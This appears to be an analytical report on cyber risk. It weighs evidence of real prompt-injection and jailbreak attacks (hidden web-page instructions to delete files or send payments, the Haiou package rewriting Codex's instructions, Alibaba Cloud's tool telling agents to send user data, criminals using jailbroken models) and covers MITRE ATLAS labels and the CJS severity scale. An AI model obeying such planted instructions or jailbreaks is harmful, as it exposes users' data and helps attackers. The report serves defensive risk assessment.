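Both findings can be right, because exploit code can greatly raise the odds of an attack and still leave them low. Bettini reports exploit code for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. Even if that included all of the roughly 422 exploited flaws, only 4% of the flaws with exploit code would have confirmed attacks. That would be about four times the overall rate, so exploit code is useful in a model, but an analyst who predicted an attack whenever exploit code existed would be wrong at least 96% of the time. Much of the new code is AI-generated, and some of it does not work.

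Ready-to-run code is a much stronger sign of exploitation. Jacobs and colleagues found exploitation activity in the test month for 60.5% of the flaws covered by Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to carry out attacks. Some of that activity may have come from researchers and testers, since the sensors can't distinguish them from criminals.

Attackers also exploit flaws that have no published exploit code. More than half of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were first discovered because attackers were already using them, and about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. An organisation that waits for a published demonstration will respond too late to many of these flaws.

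### Whether attacks are getting faster

Kutscher (2026) reported in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimated the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days in 2025, meaning that the average attack began a week before the patch. The figure was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But in November 2026 Lbath and colleagues, using a different measure, found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened. A third measure, from VulnCheck, does show a speed-up.

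| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Patch release | First known attack | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | Listing by CISA | Flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record | Median of 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | First evidence of exploitation | All flaws first seen exploited in the period, however old | Median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 in the first half of 2026 |

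Suppose attackers start using a flaw on 1 June, the vendor publishes the patch and the CVE on 20 June, and CISA lists the flaw on 22 June. Mandiant's method gives −19 days, and Lbath and colleagues' method gives 2 days. If the attackers had started on 1 May, Mandiant's figure would be −50 days, but Lbath and colleagues' figure would still be 2. Attackers could therefore be starting increasingly early before disclosure without affecting the November review's results. The review also leaves out flaws that CISA listed after 90 days, which could account for much of the speed-up VulnCheck found.

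Mandiant's mean depends on the mix of flaws. It fell from 32 days to five in 2023 partly because 97 of the 138 exploited flaws were zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. More zero-days do not explain the later fall, since Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Attackers may have started earlier, or a few very long campaigns may have pulled the mean down. The mean covers only flaws that attackers used, so a low figure does not imply that a typical new flaw is already under attack.

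The November review's more telling result concerns the assumption that demonstrations lead to attacks. AI developers have shown that their models can turn a public patch into a working exploit within hours. The review followed CISA's listings for flaws published up to mid-July 2026 and found no matching change in the speed of attacks. Lbath and colleagues can't tell whether defenders have kept up or attackers are not yet using such models at scale.

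An organisation has to plan for attacks both before and after a patch is released. Until a patch is available, the organisation depends on limiting what an intruder could reach. After that, a delay of a few days can matter. CISA now tells US federal agencies to patch within as little as three days when factors such as known exploitation and exposure to the internet make a flaw especially dangerous.

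### The cost of treating every flaw as urgent

The 1.4% ratio is imperfect but usable as a rough planning rate. At that rate, attackers will exploit about 14 of every 1,000 newly published flaws. A team that treats all 1,000 as urgent handles about 70 flaws for each one that attackers exploit.

That can still be worth it. Let *c* be the extra cost of handling one flaw urgently, *p* the chance that attackers use it, *q* the chance that such an attack reaches this organisation, and *L* the loss that urgent handling would prevent compared with waiting for the next routine update. Urgent handling pays when

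*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a hospital spends €500 on an urgent, tested update to a server, and attacks would reach that server through one in ten exploited flaws. With *p* at 1.4%, the update is worth its cost if it would prevent a loss of more than about €357,000. Ransomware in the patient record system could easily cause a loss that large, but an attack on the canteen's menu page would not. If updates install themselves and cost €5 each, the threshold drops to about €3,600, and the hospital should leave automatic updates on.

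Few organisations could treat every flaw as urgent. In research that Jacobs and colleagues cite, companies typically fixed about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. Better sorting reduces the number of fixes needed. In the December 2022 test, a team that fixed every flaw with a high or critical CVSS rating would have covered 82% of the flaws under attack, but would have had to fix 58% of all CVEs. Choosing by EPSS score gave the same coverage by fixing 7.3%. That is about two fixes for each attacked flaw covered, instead of 17. The test counted attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded, so neither number is comparable with the 70 above.

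Both methods would have missed 18% of the flaws under attack, and one miss can be very expensive. Suciu and colleagues note that expert advice on which patches to prioritise initially left out the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms that spread worldwide in 2017. Installing 70 updates to avoid one such miss may be worthwhile for a system whose failure would stop a hospital from treating patients.

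### What carries over to AI attacks

AI products also contain ordinary software flaws, and organisations can use EPSS and KEV lists for these as usual. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, with OpenClaw among the products affected. Attackers used two flaws to break into VulnCheck's decoy machines running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, where they stole login credentials and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Neither flaw was on CISA's KEV list.

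Exploitation is harder to measure for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most have no CVE, so EPSS can't score them. Nobody has a full count of published AI attacks or of those that criminals have used, so the exploitation rate can't be calculated. These attacks often have no patch date either, which makes it hard to measure how quickly they are exploited. The sensors behind EPSS mostly match known patterns, so they could easily miss a reworded prompt injection.

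The 1% figure could also be too low for AI attacks. A software flaw often goes unused because turning a crash into a working exploit takes skill and time. A published prompt injection is ordinary text and may work as printed or with slight rewording. Attackers still need a way to profit from it, so some demonstrated attacks should still go unused, but the proportion can't be estimated from software data.

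An analyst should therefore not enter 1.4% in the risk register as the likelihood of a jailbreak or a prompt injection. The record of software exploitation is more useful as a guide to weighing evidence. An attack tool that anyone can run should raise the estimate more than a laboratory result, and a confirmed attack on a similar organisation should raise it more than either. A lack of recorded attacks should lower it only a little, because few organisations have sensors that would detect one.

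## Which attacks on AI systems have been seen in real use

Adversarial examples have a longer record than any other published attack on AI. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. Research on them grew quickly after a 2013 paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. By early 2025, more than 18,000 works had cited it, over 7,700 of them on adversarial examples in image classification, according to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025).

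Researchers have shown how altered inputs might mislead a self-driving car or get malware past a detector. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both of Cisco, knew of no documented case in which a malicious actor had used gradient-based adversarial examples to cause harm in a working system. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker calculates how each small change to the input would affect the model's output, then makes the changes with the greatest effect.

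Intrusion detection systems search network traffic for signs of a break-in. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and co-authors, in a collaboration between companies and universities, could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeats the point, but it relies on Apruzzese's earlier work and describes no new search.

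Attackers usually fool AI systems by simple means, such as wearing a mask in front of a camera. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages just by talking to it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) uses this case to show what people can do without any machine learning. The record therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that attackers made little or no use of the method that researchers studied most.

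Researchers often study attacks that need more access than a real attacker would have. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six attack types they examined were relevant to some real systems, but researchers often assumed that an attacker could alter an impractically large share of the training data or send the model an unrealistic number of queries. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that researchers usually attack a model on its own, while a real attacker has to get through the whole system around it. Researchers also tend to limit themselves to changes that people can't see, although criminals have no reason to do so. Against intrusion detection, changes that require no knowledge of the model are easier to make and more practical.

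Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four things that encourage attackers to adopt an AI technique: lower costs, larger scale, ease of use and a better chance of getting past defences. Gradient-based attacks are expensive and hard to use. But meeting all four conditions may not lead to more attacks. Phishing emails written by language models seemed to meet them, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing between 2022 and 2023. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspect that writing the emails had never limited the criminals.

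Jailbreaks and prompt injections are much easier to copy than adversarial examples because they require only ordinary writing. The older record of attacks is therefore weak evidence about how often they are used, and several groups have looked for them directly.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

Google searched for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a web archive of monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion pages. It consists mostly of static pages, such as blogs and forums, and omits most social media.

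Much of the text that resembles an attack is harmless, because security researchers quote examples in papers and tutorials. Google therefore filtered the pages in three stages. It first searched for typical phrases. Gemini, its language model, then judged what the suspicious text was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. Google sorted what remained into these groups:

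- pranks, such as changing the tone in which an assistant replies;
- guidance from site owners who want AI summaries to include some extra context;
- attempts to make assistants promote one business over others;
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that sends them to a page that never finishes loading;
- attempts to steal data, which were few and simple;
- attempts at destruction, such as getting an agent to delete every file on the user's computer.

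Google thought the destructive instructions unlikely to work, and took most of them for experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would triple in a year. But Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Google found few advanced attacks of the kind researchers published in 2025, although it had expected attackers to exploit what researchers had shown to be possible. It concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale. This is evidence that publication does not quickly lead to use, though some of the methods had been public for less than a year. The web archive Google searched also contains no private email, which attacks like EchoLeak and ReLeak use to reach their targets.

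*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) gives the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They added cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. After reviewing 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections. Those from Common Crawl appeared on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million searched.

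About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in its code. Their aims were mostly different from a thief's:

| Aim of the injection | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, nearly always by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Expose AI bots, for example when they fill in a form | 3,096 |
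| Override the system's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators themselves placed about 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl, often to stop AI companies from collecting their content, though some injections had more than one aim. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, so the owners of those pages can't have taken the idea from research published in 2025.

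Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked by giving 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. In each run, they asked the model to summarise the page. The models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, without the formatting that shows which text is hidden. For closed commercial models, the rate across all formats was 0.6%. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

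These rates apply to the crude instructions found on the web and don't show how often a carefully designed attack would work. Summarising a page is also much simpler than acting on it, so an agent that can send email or make payments could do better or worse. The search relied on known English phrases and would have missed a site that shows its instructions only to AI agents, so Khodayari and colleagues treat their count as a minimum.

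### What two security companies reported

Two companies that sell protection against these attacks describe the situation more dramatically. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, wrote that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect prompt injection. Sewani, writing for Forcepoint, reached the same conclusion in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

Unit 42's most serious case, reported in December 2025, is a scam page selling "military glasses". The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. The attacker was a real criminal who could plausibly have profited, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against an ad checker in use.

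Unit 42's statistics are harder to interpret. Of the injections it recorded, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker seems to want, so an instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no system that reads the page has a database to delete.

Sewani analyses ten live pages, one of which contains instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. That site is also on Unit 42's list, so the two reports share some evidence. Another page contains a request for a secret key, but it may be a puzzle because it also mentions a "flag", the usual word for the prize in a hacking competition. Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but doesn't show an AI agent taking one.

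The companies' reports and the academic study also differ over what repeated wording means. Sewani reads the shared wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases, but saw no evidence of coordination. People copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

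### Criminals and extremists using jailbroken models

Evidence of real use is stronger for jailbreaks, where the attacker misuses a model to harm someone else. But many of these claims reach readers third-hand, without their original caveats.

The terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, according to reports cited in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* says the reports are based on a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. The interviewees said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to plan attacks and build more powerful explosives. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives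 held training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters, and taught commanders to jailbreak the models.

Several people described similar sessions, which makes it credible that the training took place. How much the jailbreaks contributed is less clear. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's more cautious wording, that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". It also quotes a former member who described simply asking how to build a bomb and getting an answer, which may not have involved a jailbreak. Former members' memories are not enough to establish what a model answered or whether the answer was correct.

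Most original reports of criminal use come from security companies and AI vendors. The security company Trend Micro investigated a lone Russian-speaking fraudster who used a jailbroken Gemini to distribute malware, run investment scams and impersonate an American veteran. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) reports that the fraudster's Telegram channel had more than 17,000 followers. The operation started in 2021 and was mostly manual until 2025, so at least some of the fraud would have happened without the jailbreak.

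Access to jailbroken models is also for sale. Charrier and colleagues describe Xanthorox, an underground service that claims to have its own model but relies on jailbroken commercial ones. A user called Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude on a Russian-language forum on 31 March, then offered an attack tool for sale there on 21 June. Cato Networks, which found the posts, reported that Trim had used a $4 grey-market access key, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*.

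Vendors can see more of the misuse of their models than outsiders can, but not all misuse involves a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, that used ChatGPT to develop and refine malware. A model may help with harmless-looking parts of such a project without anyone bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks.

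In the largest case, one operator used AI to break into nine government agencies in Mexico, and the AI carried out more than 5,000 commands. The breach shows that AI misuse has caused serious harm. Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026) also presents it as proof that criminal use has become routine, but one breach can't establish that, and Check Point has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells security products.

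### Incidents from late 2026

Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (3 November 2026) reported a new kind of case. A free package called Haiou offers to jailbreak Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for users who want to get round its safeguards. It also targets those users by changing the agent's standing instructions so that Codex responds to an ordinary greeting by advertising a third-party AI service.

*Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) reports that Check Point saw no theft of company data and has no indication that the advertised service is malicious. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, detected the attempted injection in Check Point's tests and did not follow it. The harm so far is an unwanted advertisement, but an attacker could use the same access to bias technical advice or collect confidential files. An organisation can check for this by finding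 out which add-ons and instruction files its developers have installed.

In early December a Chinese developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had given the AI agent using it instructions to send the user's login name, the computer's public internet address, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the practice on 2 December, called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop.

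The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any other user's agent supplied anything. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The case still matters for judging exposure because the instructions came from a large supplier through its own verified connection. A company that told its agents to distrust unfamiliar websites but trust its cloud provider would have had no protection.

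### How well demonstrations predict attacks

People who say attackers "use" a technique may mean that someone tried it, that it worked, or that it caused a loss. The cases look quite different when sorted by these three meanings.

| Attack | Tried in real use | Worked | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based adversarial examples | No documented malicious case | In research | None documented |
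| Instructions hidden in web pages | Thousands of cases, few aimed at theft | In 1.6% of Khodayari and colleagues' test runs | No confirmed loss in the four studies |
| Scam page aimed at AI ad checkers | Yes | Not confirmed | None confirmed |
| Haiou | Yes | Yes, on Codex | Unwanted advertising |
| Alibaba Cloud's instructions to agents | Yes | No known case | None known |
| Jailbreaks used by criminals | Yes | Yes | Fraud, though the jailbreak's share is unclear |

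Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes the first known malware to contain text meant to make an AI security tool classify it as harmless, though the attempt failed.

None of the four web studies could have captured every attack. A victim may not recognise a successful data leak, and a company that does notice one may not disclose it. The visible cases also over-represent careless attackers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) argues that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums. The missing evidence justifies wider estimates, but it can't by itself justify high ones, because the same reasoning would make any unobserved attack count as common.

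Cost helps explain why serious attempts are still rare. Let *s* be the chance that an agent obeys a planted instruction, *g* the attacker's gain if it does, *c* the cost per attempt and *r* what the attacker could earn from the same effort by other means. A rational attacker uses the technique when

*s* × *g* − *c* > *r*

Hiding text in a web page costs almost nothing, so attackers are probably held back by the low expected gain. Suppose 0.6% of agents obey an instruction to pay $5,000, but only one agent in 1,000 can make a payment. The attacker then earns about 3 cents per visiting agent. If one in ten could pay, the attacker would earn $3. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an attack can become profitable without new research, simply because companies give their agents more permissions. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents are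 becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to reduce their costs.

It is less clear whether publication speeds up use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that criminals could exploit a powerful jailbreak if a researcher published it before the vendor had a fix. Trim turned a working method into a tool in under three months, but Trim also wrote the original guide, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of academic papers. Boko Haram's members reportedly learned from visiting trainers, and most of the web injections in the October 2025 snapshot were older than the research that might have inspired them.

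Attackers can also find methods for themselves. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) records a forum user's unconfirmed claim to have bypassed the restrictions of Claude Fable 5 within a day of its release. There is better evidence that attackers don't need the latest research. Researchers, including one of the two co-authors, combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in two of the four leading models tested. Keeping a new paper secret would not have prevented this, and would have left defenders knowing less.

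Greshake and co-authors described indirect prompt injection against real applications in 2023, and by December 2025 a scammer was trying it on ad checkers. An organisation that waits for a confirmed loss before preparing may then need months to change permissions, contracts and staff habits. Restricting what an assistant can do also works against methods that nobody has published yet, so the effort is useful even if attackers never use the method in a particular paper.

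Raff and colleagues make the case against treating every paper as a forecast. Defences have a price, and they calculate when it is worth paying. Suppose a model is right with probability *A*, a share *p* of its inputs are attacks, and hardening the model would reduce its accuracy by *z*. If every attack fools the ordinary model, none fools the hardened one, and all errors cost the same, hardening pays only when

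*z* < *A* × *p*

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a defence can lower its accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points before it causes more errors than it prevents. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit is less than a hundredth of a point, even before counting the cost of training. Raff and colleagues accept that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error, which would justify giving up more accuracy. But a company that hardened its models against every published attack would often lose more through extra mistakes than it saved.

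On this evidence, research is a useful guide to some broad kinds of attack that organisations will face, but an unreliable guide to which individual techniques attackers will use. Criminals already use jailbreaks, and people already plant instructions for AI agents, so an organisation should expect more of both. Whether attackers will adopt a new method depends mainly on whether it works without inside access, whether it is profitable, and whether something easier would do the same job. A bank could reasonably stop its email assistant from sending unsupervised messages to outsiders before anyone has attacked the assistant. The bank has much less reason to commission a special defence because a new paper reports a high success rate against a model it doesn't use.

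## Rating how serious a finding is

Once someone has checked a finding, the analyst needs to rate how serious it is. An attack may be serious because there is good evidence that attackers use it, or because it would do great harm if they did. A register with a single column marked high, medium or low doesn't show which the analyst meant. Published scales cover each separately. MITRE's technique maturity labels grade the evidence of use, and the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale grades the harm a jailbreak permits.

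### Grading the evidence of use

MITRE added maturity labels to its ATLAS catalogue in September 2025. There are three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has been effective in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

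A technique's rating rises as new evidence appears. For example, a hidden-instruction attack is rated "feasible" when researchers make it work on a standalone model in a laboratory, "demonstrated" when testers make it work on something like a real email assistant with a full inbox, and "realized" when an attacker uses it. The definitions include no grounds for lowering a rating, so a technique that criminals tried once and abandoned would stay "realized".

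Users can filter the ATLAS matrix by maturity, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to tell emerging threats from established ones. MITRE's release notes give the total number of techniques but not the number at each maturity level. However, the downloadable data file includes each technique's level, so an analyst can count the techniques at each level with a short script and use the monthly comparison to check for any that have moved to realized.

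A technique must have worked to be labelled feasible or demonstrated, but it only needs to have been used to be labelled realized. The scam page aimed at AI ad checkers could therefore count as a realized attack, although nobody has confirmed that it fooled one. The realized label also doesn't show how often attackers use a technique or how much damage it has done.

A second difficulty is that MITRE labels whole techniques, while the analyst is rating one finding. Criminals already use jailbreaks, so jailbreaking in general meets the definition of realized. A jailbreak that a researcher published yesterday belongs to the same technique, even if nobody else has tried it. The analyst should grade the finding with the same three words and record the ATLAS label for the technique next to it. ReLeak, for instance, is a demonstrated attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and belongs to a family of attacks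 that real attackers have tried elsewhere.

Neither grade takes account of the organisation's own systems. If a ministry has one public chatbot and no coding agents, a feasible attack on that chatbot might matter to it, but a realized attack on coding agents doesn't.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic published the CJS draft in early July 2026, when it restored its model Claude Fable 5 after a brief suspension following a reported jailbreak. It prepared the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the episode showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks. A common scale would let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) noted that the project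 considers what a jailbreak leads to as well as whether one is possible. This is sensible because someone will probably find a jailbreak for any model.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | 0 if it adds nothing | 4 if it gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
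| Breadth | How many different hacking tasks it works on | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Full score if it is already public |

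Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills, though they can look alike. Capability gain is high when the output helps even an experienced hacker. Ease of weaponization depends on how little skill with language models an attacker needs to get that output. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter days to set up but then produces excellent attack code would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those two.

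Getting a blocked answer out of a model does not by itself show that someone has gained much capability. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would slip through. It wants to block requests such as writing ransomware and developing exploits, but the classifiers also block many lower-risk requests, such as searching for flaws that other tools can already find. Someone who gets past the classifiers but obtains only lower-risk help has found a real but not very dangerous gap.

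The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and a table converts the sum into a provisional level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). In short:

- if capability gain = 0, the level is CJS-0;
- if capability gain > 0, the provisional level depends on capability gain + breadth + ease + discoverability;
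- the final level may be above the provisional level but never below it.

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one before, so averaging the levels would be misleading, and two CJS-2 findings are not equal to one CJS-4.

Without the stop at zero, a useless jailbreak could get a high total. For example, a public prompt that works first time and makes a model explain twenty textbook attacks would score well on breadth, ease and discoverability, but give attackers nothing they couldn't look up. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example of the kind common in tutorials as CJS-0.

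Publishing a jailbreak can raise its CJS level because discoverability counts towards the total. A jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence scores 0 for discoverability, but it gets the full score once someone posts it on a forum, where more people can find and misuse it. Since the level can rise without any change to the model, a CJS level in a risk register needs a date.

In the last step, assessors may use their judgement to raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for doing so. The jailbreak may have produced something severe in its own right, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix. Or it may be much worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

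Assessors may not lower the level, so a vendor cannot calculate a high level for its own product and then justify a lower one. The vendor can still give low scores on the four axes, and those scores also require judgement.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j 2, a widely used piece of Java software, that let attackers run almost any code on an affected system. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which most organisations use for software flaws.

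Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding the Log4Shell flaw, and rates the jailbreak at different dates. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021. The jailbreak would then have given an attacker a way into a vast number of systems that nobody knew how to defend, so the capability gain is above zero and the assessor goes on to score the other axes. A technique that found only this flaw would score 0 for breadth, but the assessor could still raise the level, because Anthropic lists a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as one of the reasons to do so.

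Now suppose someone uses the jailbreak on a present-day model, which finds the same flaw in the same code. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the assessor stops at CJS-0. The flaw's CVSS score is still 10, because an unpatched server is as easy to take over as it was in 2021.

The rule against lowering a level therefore applies only within one assessment, and a later assessment can give a lower level. Allowing this is right for deciding how urgently a vendor should fix a jailbreak, because blocking it achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it can mislead an organisation that reads the level as a measure of danger. As freely available models get better at hacking, jailbreaks of the leading models will add less to what attackers can already do. The CJS levels of those jailbreaks will fall, even though a hospital,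 for example, would face more capable attackers.

### Objections to the CJS scale

The scale covers only cyber misuse. A jailbreak that produced instructions for explosives would have no CJS level, however dangerous it was. Fraud that involves no malware or other hacking is also outside the scope of Anthropic's cyber classifiers. For the fraudster who used a jailbroken Gemini to spread malware and run investment scams, the rating would probably cover only the malware.

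Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the four axes as a solid foundation but raises a more serious objection, that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. Anthropic had a stake in how the scale treats capability gain, because its own tests had shown that several weaker models could reproduce the behaviour that led to Fable 5's suspension, and a jailbreak like that scores low on this axis. The axis is still reasonable, as the Log4Shell example shows, but the score depends heavily on which other models the assessor compares and how well they are tested. A vendor that gives a low score because "other models can do this too" should publish the comparison. Outsiders may not be able to use government testing to check it, because the process that US agencies had to set up by August for measuring frontier models' abilities is classified,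 according to Axios.

Researchers and vendors already dispute how severe findings are. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, despite this role, developers listen but contest how severe a finding is, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. The CJS scale would at least narrow such disputes to four questions with written criteria, but it has no rule for who decides when the two sides still disagree.

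Resilient Cyber would prefer a neutral home for the scale, ideally at OWASP, which is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8. AIVSS is broader, covering problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. The blog's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST, CISA and MITRE, so AI vendors would have a say without being in charge.

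For a deploying organisation, the scale's main weakness is that it measures danger to the world and not loss to a customer. Resilient Cyber gives the example of one jailbreak used against a customer service chatbot and against a model that can act on its own in a company's production systems. The technique and its CJS level are the same in both cases, but the second company could lose far more. Anthropic can't be expected to know what permissions each customer has given its model. The customer has to add that information, and Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did so with CVSS.

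The main development since July came in November, when the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. The proposal suggests that developers are converging on what to measure, but it leaves the rating to the industry. Anthropic's document still describes CJS as an early draft, so it is too early for organisations to write CJS levels into contracts or base automatic deadlines on them.

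### Why CVSS fits jailbreaks poorly

Security teams already have CVSS scores in their tools and might reasonably ask why jailbreaks need anything else. CVSS scores a flaw from 0 to 10, and 9 or more counts as critical. The base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with the damage to confidentiality (whether an attacker could read data), integrity (whether they could change it) and availability (whether they could stop the system from working). It covers damage to both the vulnerable system and others connected to it.

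Those questions are the right ones for EchoLeak, since an outsider could read a company's internal data through a named product. Intigriti's *Beyond CVSS* also treats CVSS as the right tool for many AI security findings, but argues that harmful outputs need to be scored by their outcomes and for the particular customer. Intigriti has a commercial interest in how customers score flaws, because it runs programmes that pay researchers to report them.

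The CVSS questions have no good answers when someone jailbreaks a model to write malware. The model works normally, no data leaks from it, and the victim is a stranger whose computer may have no connection to it. An assessor could record no damage, which would give a score of 0, or count everything the malware might ever do, which would push nearly every such jailbreak towards 10. CVSS also does not include a success rate, although a jailbreak that works once in 200 attempts is very different from one that works every time. It also leaves out what attackers could already do without the flaw, the factor that changes the result in the Log4Shell example.

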